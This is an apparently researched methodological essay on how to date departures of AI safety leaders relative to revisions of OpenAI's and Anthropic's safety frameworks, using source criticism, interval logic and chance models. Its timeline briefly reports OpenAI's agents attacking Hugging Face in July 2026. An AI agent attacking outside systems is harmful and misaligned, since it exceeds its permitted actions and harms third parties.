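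The choice of date can reverse the order of two departures. René Mayrhofer, Google's director for Android platform security, was not an AI safety leader, but he resigned over the same Pentagon deal as Turner. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) reported his farewell note on 12 June, and *Why I Left Google DeepMind* reports that he was serving out his notice until August. Mayrhofer left 33 days before Turner by announcement date, but at least 17 days after Turner by last working day.

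Announcement dates are easier to find than effective dates and are usually exact. Three of the four cases in the table above have an announcement date precise to the day, and none has an effective date that precise. Anyone compiling a list from effective dates will therefore have wide intervals and may be unable to put some events in order. But an announcement date, however exact, does not show when authority changed, and using it for that purpose would make the list look more certain than the evidence allows.

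The worst option is to use effective dates where they exist and fill the gaps with announcement dates. The public usually hears about quiet role changes late and ordinary resignations early, so this would date some events too late and others too early. An announcement date can still serve as one end of an interval, because a change reported as having already happened took effect no later than the report. Without the words "three weeks ago", the evidence would have placed Candela's departure from Preparedness anywhere between July 2024, when he took over the team, and 14 April 2025.

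## What press reports, social media posts and company filings can show

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move out of Preparedness can be dated to within a week only because he mentioned it on LinkedIn. Most other entries on a list of safety leaders also depend on a single source, so a codebook should record the type of source for each date.

### Memos and company statements

A leaked memo is good evidence of what a company told its own staff. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation comes from Mark Chen's memo, which Wired saw and PYMNTS summarised. The memo establishes the new titles and reporting lines. But Chen was also trying to persuade his staff, so the reason he gave for the merger may not be the whole reason. Wired chose which lines to quote, and PYMNTS chose from those, so if a summary gives no leaving date, Chen may not have given one or a reporter may have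 left it out.

A leak also depends on someone deciding to talk. A Platformer column broke the news that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team, and the columnist disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor. A coder should note this connection and look for a second source, though it does not make the report wrong.

Company statements are reliable on whether someone has left, because a company has little to gain from confirming a departure that did not happen. They are much less useful on dates and reasons. When Chen commented publicly on Johannes Heidecke's exit, Chen thanked him and welcomed a "next chapter" under Mia Glaese but gave no date or reason. When Fortune reported on the departures of AGI safety researchers in August 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record and thought "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial, which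 gave a coder nothing to record.

Sometimes a spokesperson supplies a date. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, one told Business Insider on a Friday that Robinson had left OpenAI the week before. That Friday was probably 2 October 2026, so he would have left between 21 and 27 September, a reporting lag of 5 to 11 days.

### Posts, profiles and web pages

A departing employee's own post is usually the best source for the announcement date, and often for the last working day too. Joshua Achiam wrote on 8 July 2026 that he would leave OpenAI on 24 July, according to 莊 in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*. He said he had no particular reason, had been thinking about it for a long time and felt the moment was right. A coder can accept both dates but should record the explanation as his own account.

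Such posts are less helpful for dating when someone stopped making decisions. DailyAI's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023) reported on 22 July 2023 that Willner had announced his exit on LinkedIn, citing the job's effect on his family life. He would stay on as an adviser until the end of the year, while Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, temporarily oversaw his team. A list of changes in authority should therefore date his exit to July, although a list of departures from the company could use December.

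People write their own LinkedIn entries, usually date jobs only to the month, and can change them later without leaving a public record. Job titles are also easy to misread. Mint reported, citing Robinson's profile, that OpenAI had promoted him to lead its Safety Systems team in 2024. But PYMNTS reported that Heidecke became head of safety systems that year, and other reporting describes Robinson as leading transparency work within the safety team. He may have led one team inside Safety Systems, which a reporter could easily mistake for leading the whole organisation. Anyone who copied Mint's description would list Robinson as a head of safety, a post he probably never held.

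Archived web pages can show roughly when a company removed a person's name from a team page. If the Internet Archive's copy from 3 March lists the person and its copy from 20 April does not, the company removed the name between those dates. The person may have changed roles before the edit, because companies often update such pages late, or after it, if the company edited the page ahead of time. A coder therefore needs other evidence to date the role change.

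Job advertisements are worth archiving as well, because companies take them down once they have filled the post. OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025 offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE reported that the post was in the Safety Systems organisation and that its holder would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. These details are useful evidence of the job's authority, but the advertisement shows only that OpenAI was recruiting in December, not when the post became vacant.

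### Which changes reach the news

Sociologists who study protest faced the same problem decades ago, because newspapers were often their only record of who had demonstrated and when. Earl, Martin, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) reviewed that research in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*. They distinguish selection bias, which concerns which events newspapers cover, from description bias, which concerns how accurately newspapers report those events. They concluded that the basic facts in published stories tend to be fairly accurate, but that coverage depends on the type of event, the news organisation and the issue.

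Researchers can measure selection bias in the news by comparing coverage with a more complete record. Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, used police records of 382 public events in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994. Local newspapers covered 32% of them and favoured events that were large, involved conflict or took place in central locations. No such record exists for safety leadership changes, so nobody can calculate an equivalent percentage, but journalists probably cover quiet handovers less often than angry resignations.

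Reporters also pay more attention to some companies. Suppose OpenAI and Google each have ten leadership changes in safety, and the press reports eight of OpenAI's and three of Google's. A list based on those reports would make OpenAI look more than twice as unstable as Google. The true difference in coverage is unknown, but OpenAI's business executives are regularly in the news, and stories about them often mention safety staff. Axios reported Sandhini Agarwal's July 2026 exit in one line of an August article mostly about OpenAI's commercial leadership. A comparable exit at Google DeepMind or Meta might never be reported.

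Google DeepMind's best-documented departure in 2026 became public because Alex Turner wrote about his own. Before that, he had won more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon deal, according to reports cited by NDTV. A colleague who objected as strongly but left without posting about it would probably be missing from every list of departures. A short list for Google or Meta is therefore weak evidence that few people left.

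Uneven coverage is a bigger problem when it varies with what a researcher wants to explain. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, examined the finding that areas of Afghanistan with mobile phone coverage had more violence. Phones also make it easier for news of an attack to reach a journalist. He compared news-based data with the military's incident records and showed that better reporting accounted for a substantial part of the apparent effect.

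Like a phone mast, a framework revision could increase how many events are reported without increasing how many occur. Suppose one safety leader changes role every month, and reporters normally notice three in ten of these changes. In the three months around a revision, they look harder and notice nine in ten. The list would then show changes at three times the usual rate near the revision. An exit that makes news also leads reporters to mention earlier ones, as when Tom's Guide linked Chloé Bakalar's departure with Heidecke's and Achiam's.

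Weidmann suggests checking whether a result holds for the most severe events, which journalists are likely to report wherever they happen. For safety leaders, the nearest equivalent would be changes in who leads a whole safety organisation. If departures cluster around revisions only when the list includes less prominent staff, extra press attention is a likely explanation.

Description bias is usually less serious. *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compared news-based and military records of the same incidents in Afghanistan, and found the reported locations too imprecise for analysis at scales much finer than about 50 kilometres. Dates can also be imprecise. In mid-August 2026 Axios wrote that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, had announced his departure that week "along with the head of ethics, head of safety and chief futurist".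 Achiam had announced his departure, and Wired had reported Heidecke's, about a month earlier. The article gives the correct order further down, but a coder who stopped at the first mention would record a cluster of departures in August that did not happen.

### Agreements that kept former staff silent

Some people say nothing because they have signed an agreement not to. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Within a week the company told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise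 it, unless it had made the same promise to them.

These terms restricted criticism, but someone who signed could still announce that they had left. The terms would therefore have affected the reasons recorded in a list of departures more than the dates. A former employee's silence before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they had no objections. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to speak and may help explain why journalists relied on him for accounts of other people's departures.

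The release could also produce a false trend. If former staff criticised OpenAI more often after May 2024, some of the increase may have come from people who already had the same complaints but could not voice them. A researcher who compares the number of public protests from year to year should mark the date of the release.

### Two exits with misleading dates

Later reporting can make a date less accurate, as Candela's case shows. SiliconANGLE's December article left out his internship and attributed the vacancy to his move to recruiting. By the usual account, he took the recruiting job in July 2025, so a coder who followed the article would date his March exit from Preparedness at least 99 days too late. The coder would also wrongly record him as running the team when OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April.

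This kind of error is easy to make and to copy. A reporter writing background can easily find the former head's current job but miss a short internship before it that few people had noticed. The next reporter may then use that article as a source. For dates, a coder should therefore prefer the earliest account that describes the change directly. Later accounts often explain the reasons better, because more people have talked by then.

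The other error is treating the 24 July leaving date in Chang's story about a "safety chief" as Heidecke's. It was Achiam's, and the time of publication helps to confirm this. The story appeared at 08:31 on 9 July in Taipei, which was 17:31 on 8 July in San Francisco. Achiam had announced his exit that day, and Wired did not report Heidecke's until 10 July.

After 10 July, anyone searching for the day OpenAI's safety chief left would find Chang's story and could easily attach its date, 24 July, to Heidecke. The mistake would be hard to notice because aidatumpoint reported that Heidecke was leaving "at the end of July", and 24 July could pass for a more precise version of that date. Fortune instead places his departure in early July, when the news came out. A codebook can prevent the mix-up by accepting an exact date only from a source that also names the person.

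### Estimating the events that both lists missed

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many events are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked.

Suppose one list has 12 leadership changes, another has 10, and 6 changes appear on both. The second list found 6 of the 12 changes on the first, or half of them. If it also found half of all the changes that happened, its 10 entries are half of the total:

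estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different changes, and an estimated 4 more are missing from both. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 19, with a 95% range of roughly 14 to 25. The real total cannot be below 16, because the lists contain that many.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a change more likely to be on the other. Lists of safety leaders break this assumption because their compilers read the same sources. Suppose 30 changes happened, and two compilers independently found 12 and 10 of them. Their lists would share about 4 changes (12 × 10 / 30), and the formula would correctly estimate a total of 30 (12 × 10 / 4). If both compilers used the same Wired stories, the overlap might rise to 6 and the estimate would fall to 20,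 making the lists look more complete than they are.

Heavy press coverage of a departure has the same effect. For the period up to April 2025, Obsolete's list of OpenAI departures has seven people and Gizmodo's has two, both of whom are also on Obsolete's list. The formula gives 7 × 2 / 2 = 7, which would mean that Obsolete missed nobody. But Gizmodo's two were Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, whose exits received so much coverage that almost any list would include them. Their presence on both lists therefore can't be used to estimate how many obscure changes both lists missed.

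Matching mistakes also distort the estimate. If a coder missed that "safety chief" on one list and "chief futurist" on the other were the same person, the overlap in the first example would fall from 6 to 5 and the estimate would rise to 24. The two lists must also use the same inclusion rule and cover the same period. Shared sources and fame usually lower the estimate, so a list-maker could report it as a probable minimum if the matching is sound.

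The best remedy is to make the second search as different as possible from the first. One coder could work from press reports while another checked archived team pages, job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. The second coder would also be more likely to find changes the company never announced.

### What listed companies must report

American companies with publicly traded shares must report changes among directors and some officers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. For departures, the item covers the chief executive, the president, the chief financial, accounting and operating officers, and anyone who does an equivalent job. It also covers "named executive officers", whose pay the company must disclose individually. These are normally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers.

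The company has four business days to file after an officer gives notice of a decision to resign, even if the officer's last day is months away. If the officer gives notice on a Monday, the company must file by Friday, assuming no public holiday. Discussing a resignation does not start the period. The company must give the date of the event but does not have to explain why an officer left. If a director resigns over a disagreement, however, the company must describe the disagreement.

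SEC guidance extends the rule to some quiet role changes. An officer who stays at the company still counts as terminated from a position if the company has taken away so many duties that the officer no longer does the job. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI's Preparedness team, the company would probably have had to report Aleksander Mądry's removal within days.

But the rule covers very few safety leaders. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta are both listed, but a head of safety at either would normally be too junior to qualify. Even the head of a subsidiary may not be covered. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but Item 5.02 would cover him only if he also held one of the positions it specifies at Alphabet or was among Alphabet's named executive officers. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the rule did not apply to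 it.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported that the company made the filing public on 26 October and planned to trade on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. On 19 November the blogger Zvi wrote that the share sale was happening that day, but he had prepared the post in advance and expected to be on a flight when readers saw it. The post is therefore evidence only of the planned date. Anyone compiling a list should take the first day of trading from Nasdaq or Anthropic.

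The prospectus must identify the company's executive officers, who can include anyone who makes company-wide policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might qualify. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also one of seven founders who together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times. That voting power does not make him an executive officer. It is still to be confirmed from the management section of the filing whether Anthropic names him as one or mentions his safety post.

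Even if it does, Form 8-K might not reveal the next handover. If Kaplan remained chief science officer but gave the safety post to someone else, he would still be an executive officer, so Anthropic would probably have nothing to report under Item 5.02. Sam McCandlish's handover to Kaplan worked the same way, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic chose to announce it.

One provision in the filing gives investors a reason to follow founders' departures. If the company that holds the founders' controlling share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which the founders lose that control. Kaplan and McCandlish are both in the group, so their exits would count, but a change in who runs safety would not.

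### What AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also describe their internal governance, but they do not have to name the people responsible or announce when those people change.

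SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk and report a serious danger to the authorities. This could help a safety researcher raise a concern, but such reports are usually confidential and would not help someone compiling a list of leadership changes to date them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has requirements for frameworks and incidents similar to those in California's law. The bill that the legislature first passed would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but later amendments brought it closer to the California law. Neither version required developers to announce a safety leader's departure. Developers must also file a statement with the state, and anyone compiling a list of leadership changes should check whether the public can see any contact named in the statement.

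The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on internal roles. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who is responsible for serious risks at each level of the organisation and to describe this in their frameworks. They must give the AI Office any updated framework within five business days of confirming it. A company that moved responsibility from one post to another might therefore have to tell the regulator, but it would not have to do so when a new person took over the same post. The public may see only a summary of the framework. Meta declined to sign the code.

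| Rule | Framework changes | Changes of safety leader |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | No general duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from 2027 | No general duty |
| EU code of practice | Updated text goes to the AI Office | Only if the division of responsibilities in the framework changes |
| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Not covered | Only for directors and covered officers, within four business days |

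These rules will make framework revisions easier to date, but not most leadership changes. They can still be of some help with leadership changes when a framework names the roles that make safety decisions. Comparing successive versions of the framework can then show when a role disappeared or lost a power, which is a reason to find out who held it.

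## Which came first, the personnel change or the framework revision

On 14 April 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had left OpenAI's Preparedness team for another job in the company. The next day, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. By those dates, the departure came first by one day. But Candela had changed jobs about three weeks before his post, and OpenAI had started the new text at least two months before publishing it. Anyone putting the two events in order has to choose a date for the revision as well as for the departure.

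### The dates of a revision

A company drafts, approves, publishes and begins to apply a revision, and these steps can be months apart. For version 2, public evidence limits when each step could have happened.

| Step | Date for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Drafting begins | 7 February 2025 or earlier |
| Approval | Between 7 February and 15 April 2025 |
| Publication | 15 April 2025, around noon |
| First launch under the new text | 16 April 2025 |

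The drafting date comes from OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report for that month's AI summit in Paris. OpenAI wrote that it was "actively working on a revised version" and planned to publish it later in the year. This gives only the latest date drafting could have begun. OpenAI also wrote that it had spent the past year collecting lessons from testing and experts, which some coders might count as the start of the revision. A codebook should say whether it counts. Counting only work on a text is stricter and easier to check.

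The approval date is usually the hardest to find, and it often matters most for claims about influence. There can be several approval dates, because the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board may each act on a different day. OpenAI gave none of these dates when it announced version 2, though it thanked the staff and outside researchers who had contributed.

A company may also apply a framework before publishing it. OpenAI described the release of its o3 model as the first launch under version 2, which it had published one day earlier, on 15 April. Staff can hardly have tested the model and written the safety report in a day, so they were probably following the new rules before publication.

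Legal deadlines will help date some future revisions. OpenAI has committed to publishing material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of adopting them. If it published an update on 30 June and met that deadline, it would have adopted the update between 31 May and 30 June. OpenAI has made no such commitment for its Preparedness Framework.

Even a company can give two dates for the same event. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night", which would be 6 August, that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI dated the same conclusion to 7 August. A one-day difference seldom matters, but it would if a departure fell on 6 August, so the coder should record the date as an interval covering both days.

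### When the order is certain

Once each event has an earliest and a latest possible day, the comparison follows one rule:

A came before B only if the latest day for A is earlier than the earliest day for B.

B came first if its latest possible date is before A's earliest possible date. If the intervals overlap, the order is unknown, and the list should mark it as unknown. If both events happened on the same known day, ordering them requires their times.

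Candela left Preparedness between 21 and 27 March 2025, before OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April. OpenAI approved the text sometime between 7 February and 15 April, a range that includes the dates of his move, so it is unclear from this evidence whether he was still in charge at approval. A list with a single "order" column could record his departure relative to publication or to approval, but not both.

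The rule's strictness is right for the main list, because a claim that one event followed another should not depend on a guessed date. But the rule treats a one-day overlap the same as a six-month overlap, and a list with many vague dates may end up with "unknown" in most rows.

### Putting a probability on an overlap

A probability can recover some of the information that the rule discards. Take an invented case in which a LinkedIn profile says only that someone left a safety post in "April 2025", and the company published its revision on 15 April. The departure could have happened on any of 30 days, and 14 of them come before the revision. If every day is equally likely:

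probability that the departure came first = 14 / 30 = 47%

There is also a 3% chance that both happened on the same day and a 50% chance that the revision came first.

When both dates are uncertain, the coder counts every possible pair of dates. Suppose the person left on some day in April and the company approved the revision on some day from 8 to 15 April. There are 30 × 8 = 240 pairs, and the departure comes first in 84 of them, or 35%. The calculation assumes that the two dates are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, the person had agreed to stay until the text was finished.

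Treating every day as equally likely is also an assumption, and often a poor one. People tend to start new jobs on a Monday or at the beginning of a month. If the coder gives 1 April half of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other 29 days, the chance that the departure came first rises from 47% to 72%, with no new evidence about the person. The coder should therefore report any probability with the interval it came from and the assumption used.

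These figures are more useful for groups of cases than for single ones. In ten cases like the first, we would expect four or five departures to have come before the revision, but we could not say which. For a single such case, 47% means the evidence hardly favours either order.

### Four pairs and two ways to date the revision

The next table compares the timing of four departures with that of framework revisions that writers might pair with them. The first comparison uses the date the company published the revision or, for OpenAI's unfinished rewrite, announced it. The second uses the start of drafting.

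| Departure and revision | Against publication or announcement | Against the start of drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Candela and Preparedness Framework version 2 | Departure first | Drafting first |
| Sutskever and the first Preparedness Framework | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sharma and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Departure first | Drafting probably first |
| Heidecke and OpenAI's planned rewrite | Departure first | Unknown |

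Three of the four departures came before the company published the revision or, in Heidecke's case, announced it. The evidence does not show that any of the departures came before the drafting.

### Candela and version 2

The date a compiler picks for Candela's move can put it before the revision, on the same day or months after it.

| Date for Candela's move | Source of the date | Order |
|---|---|---|
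| About 24 March 2025 | His own words, "three weeks ago" | 22 days before version 2 |
| 14 April 2025 | Day of his LinkedIn post | 1 day before |
| 15 April 2025 | First press report | Same day |
| July 2025 | His later move to recruiting | 77 to 107 days after |

The same-day entry can even be read as putting the revision first. Obsolete described version 2 as already published and quoted a former employee's reaction to it, so at least part of the article went online after noon. Someone who dated the departure from that article would place it a few hours after the new framework, although Candela had started his new job about three weeks earlier.

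Using the effective date makes the strongest case that the personnel change came first. The head of the team that runs the framework left without an announcement, and within a month OpenAI published a revision that dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers. A writer could suggest that his departure removed an obstacle to the revision.

The drafting history weakens the suggestion that Candela's move led to the revision. OpenAI was already working on the revision by 7 February, at least six weeks before he moved, and later said he had been closely involved in preparing it. Finishing the revision may even have prompted his move, since people may decide to change jobs after completing a large piece of work. However, the statement about his involvement is OpenAI's own account, and his involvement does not establish that he agreed with every change.

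Obsolete also noted that OpenAI published the framework shortly after the newsletter asked for comment on Candela's move. The launch of o3 the next day is a simpler explanation for the timing than the newsletter's request, since OpenAI needed to publish the new text before releasing a model under it.

The order of these two events depends on when OpenAI's leadership approved the final text and what the draft contained on 24 March. If the draft no longer included persuasion by then, Candela's departure cannot have made the removal possible. If someone removed it in April, the sequence would deserve a closer look.

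### Sutskever and the first framework

OpenAI dated the first version of its Preparedness Framework 18 December 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, lost his board seat in November 2023 and announced his departure from the company on 14 May 2024. If his exit is dated from the loss of his board seat, it came 18 to 47 days before the framework, but if it is dated from his announcement, it came 148 days after.

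The newsletter Obsolete says that Sutskever left in May, so a compiler who used only that source would record an interval of 1 to 31 May 2024, which is wholly after the framework. The rule would then give a definite order, but only because the compiler had dated his departure from the company and overlooked that his authority may have ended earlier.

With the wider interval of 1 November 2023 to 14 May 2024, the equal-likelihood method gives a 24% chance that Sutskever's authority ended before 18 December (47 of 196 days). That figure is unreliable because the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal took place in November and Sutskever was hardly visible at the company afterwards. His authority is therefore much more likely to have ended in November than in a typical week in February or March. A coder who assigned half of the probability to November would put the chance above 50%.

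Even if Sutskever lost his authority first, this case would not fit the usual claim that companies loosen their rules after a safety leader leaves, because this was OpenAI's first framework and there was no earlier version to loosen. The framework also dealt with the models OpenAI was building at the time, while Sutskever's team studied far more capable future systems. To argue that a chief scientist with full authority would have demanded stricter thresholds, a writer would need evidence of what he wanted, not only the dates.

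It would help to settle the order if we knew whether Sutskever was still making decisions for Superalignment in the weeks before 18 December, and when OpenAI started writing the framework. A draft from October 2023 would mean the work began before every possible date for his exit.

### Sharma and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

The personnel change came first, and both public dates are exact. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team, resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026, 15 days before version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February.

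Because the two dates are so close, the pair looks like good evidence to anyone who believes that rules weaken after safety staff leave. Version 3.0 was the policy's first complete rewrite, and most coders would call its main change a loosening. A reader may assume that the resignation cleared the way for the new policy, or at least that Anthropic acted soon after losing a critic.

But Anthropic would then have had only fifteen days to draft a new policy, agree on it internally and design a system of safety roadmaps and risk reports, which is very little time. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's version 2 took at least 67 days from the start of drafting to publication. If Anthropic needed as long, it started on version 3.0 by 19 December 2025. If it worked twice as fast, it would still have started around 21 January, well before Sharma resigned.

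Another rough calculation gives a similar answer. Anthropic put version 2.0 into effect on 15 October 2024 and made only smaller changes until version 3.0. If drafting was equally likely to start on any day between those two versions, the chance that it started after 9 February 2026 is about 3%. The true chance is probably lower, because a rewrite could hardly have started in the last few days before publication. A dated draft would be better evidence, but together the two calculations make it very likely that Anthropic was working on the policy while Sharma was still there.

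This reverses the order in which one event could have influenced the other, but it doesn't clear Anthropic of the suspicion raised by pairing them. Sharma may have seen the draft and resigned partly because of it, or he may have known nothing about it. In his resignation letter he warned of a world "in peril" and wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, but those reasons are too broad to show whether the draft played a part. He had no known formal role under the policy, so there is no reason to assume that he reviewed the text.

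The date of the first draft containing the weaker commitments would settle which came first. Anthropic or an outside reviewer who received an early copy could supply it. A second question is whether Sharma had access to that draft before he decided to leave, which may have been weeks before his last day at work. Until such evidence appears, the list should give 24 February as the date the revision took effect and "before 24 February, probably before 9 February" as the start of drafting.

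### Heidecke and the August 2026 rewrite

The last pair has the most events between its two dates. Johannes Heidecke's exit as OpenAI's head of safety systems became public on 10 July 2026, and 39 days later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| Week of 6 July | Heidecke tells staff that he is leaving |
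| 10 July | Wired reports his exit |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| End of July | Heidecke leaves; OpenAI reportedly splits up the Preparedness team |
| 6–7 August | OpenAI concludes that Astra may have reached the Critical threshold |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will change the framework |
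| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |

The attack cannot explain why Heidecke decided to leave, because he told staff before it happened, but it could have prompted the framework revision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that the break-in and the finding about Astra pushed OpenAI to act. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it added that the incident had underlined the urgency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That remark concerned the monitoring and security measures that OpenAI announced the same day, not the framework revision, so a coder should not use it to rule out the attack as a cause of the revision.

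In April 2025, long before Heidecke left, OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Version 2 did not specify safeguards for such models and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. Once tests suggested that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI therefore needed new rules regardless of who led safety. But OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September while still linking to the 2025 text, so the update did not come before the rating as OpenAI had expected.

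Heidecke's departure may still be connected to the revision. His post allowed him to propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and he left about three weeks before the announcement. With others now in charge of the safety teams, the people writing the new rules may have had different priorities, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this without the new text. The measures that OpenAI announced on 18 August were stricter than before, which counts against the idea that the rules were loosened, but a company can tighten its measures in practice while loosening the commitments in its framework.

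Accounts also differ on whether drafting had begun by 18 August. Axios reported that OpenAI was "in the process of rewriting" the document. OpenAI wrote only that "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", which could describe work that had not yet started. Constantin's article supports Axios but links to the Axios story, so the two should not count as independent sources. Version 2 of the framework called for a review at least once a year, so one was due by 15 April 2026. If OpenAI carried out that review and decided then to change the text, the revision began almost three months before Heidecke told anyone he was leaving.

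OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November 2026. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its newest practices. *Safety*, the page where OpenAI lists its safety posts, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November. It does list a 29 October update to the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. This update does not revise the Preparedness Framework, but anyone tracking persuasion risk should read it, because Version 2 moved persuasion out of the framework and partly into the Model Spec. On 30 November, RBC-Ukraine reported that OpenAI had called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. A coder should not record this as the new framework either, because it was a proposal for the whole industry.

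The interval rule works poorly for an unpublished revision. If the event is publication, and publication comes after November 2026, then every departure from OpenAI up to that point came "before the revision". The rule would put Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and the three researchers fired in the autumn in the same position, which is true but uninformative. The list should label 18 August as the date of an announced intention and leave the publication date empty until the revision is published.

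The choice of document can also reverse the order. OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's law on frontier AI. A codebook that follows the legal definition would therefore record a new framework on 28 May, 43 days before Heidecke's exit became public. The departure comes after that event but before the Preparedness Framework revision, so a writer could mention only one of the two and present it as the whole sequence. Listing both avoids this, as long as the list marks the Frontier Governance Framework as a new document and the Preparedness Framework change as a planned revision.

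To settle which came first, we would need to know who at OpenAI first proposed the rewrite, and when. If the proposal dates from the spring, neither Heidecke's departure nor the Hugging Face attack prompted the rewrite, and if Heidecke proposed it himself, he was one of its authors. A proposal dated after 7 August would suggest that Astra prompted it. Only a proposal from the second half of July would leave the departure and the attack as competing explanations, and the dates alone could not show which was right.

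## Time windows, chance sequences and tests of the coding

Three of the four departures compared above came before the company published or announced its revision, but chance alone could produce this pattern. If safety leaders change often and the window is long, almost every revision will have a leadership change in the window before it.

### How often chance produces a sequence

Suppose leadership changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and have nothing to do with revisions. A window of W years then contains λW changes on average. In the standard model of random events, called a Poisson process, the probability that the window contains no change is e^(−λW), so:

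chance of at least one change in the window = 1 − e^(−λW)

With two changes a year and a 90-day window, λW is 2 × 90 / 365 = 0.49, and the chance is 39%.

| Changes a year | Window before the revision | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 days | 39% |
| 6 | 90 days | 77% |
| 6 | 180 days | 95% |

A broad definition of a safety leader raises λ, and a loose reading of "soon" raises W. Someone who uses both will find a departure before nearly every revision, even at a company where departures and revisions are unrelated. Only the product of λ and W matters, so a shorter window can offset a broader definition. Six changes a year with a 30-day window give the same 39% chance as two changes a year with a 90-day window.

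The formula assumes that one departure does not make another more likely, which is wrong for safety leaders. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the same month, and news of Joshua Achiam's and Johannes Heidecke's exits came two days apart. Suppose the six changes a year come in two groups of three, with each group leaving on a single day. A 90-day window then has a 39% chance of containing a change, down from 77%, because the changes fall on only two dates a year.

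When departures cluster, the chance of finding three or more changes in the window rises from 19% to 39%. Several departures before a revision are therefore much less surprising than the formula suggests, though a single departure is somewhat more surprising. Giving people who left in the same reorganisation a shared label, and counting labels instead of people, removes part of the problem.

Revisions cluster too, as Anthropic's did in 2026, so one group of departures could come shortly before several revisions, and those matches would not be independent evidence.

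### Event coincidence analysis

*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) describes a method from climate research for counting matches between two lists of dates and comparing the count with chance. The method can be tried on OpenAI for the 974 days from 18 December 2023, the date on the company's first framework, to 18 August 2026.

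1. **Make the two lists.** One has three framework changes: version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025), the Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) and the announced rewrite (18 August 2026). The other has ten people who lost a role as head of a safety team or field: Leike, Sutskever, Mądry, Schulman, Brundage, Weng, Candela, Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke.
2. **Choose a window and a lag.** The lag moves the window further back in time. A 60-day window with a 30-day lag covers departures from 30 to 90 days before a framework change.
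3. **Count the framework changes that had a departure before them.** With a 90-day window and no lag, two of the three did, or 67%.
4. **Count the departures that had a framework change after them.** Only Candela's and Heidecke's did, which is two of ten, or 20%.
5. **Compare the count with chance.** The calculation in this step assumes that the departures fell on random days in the period.

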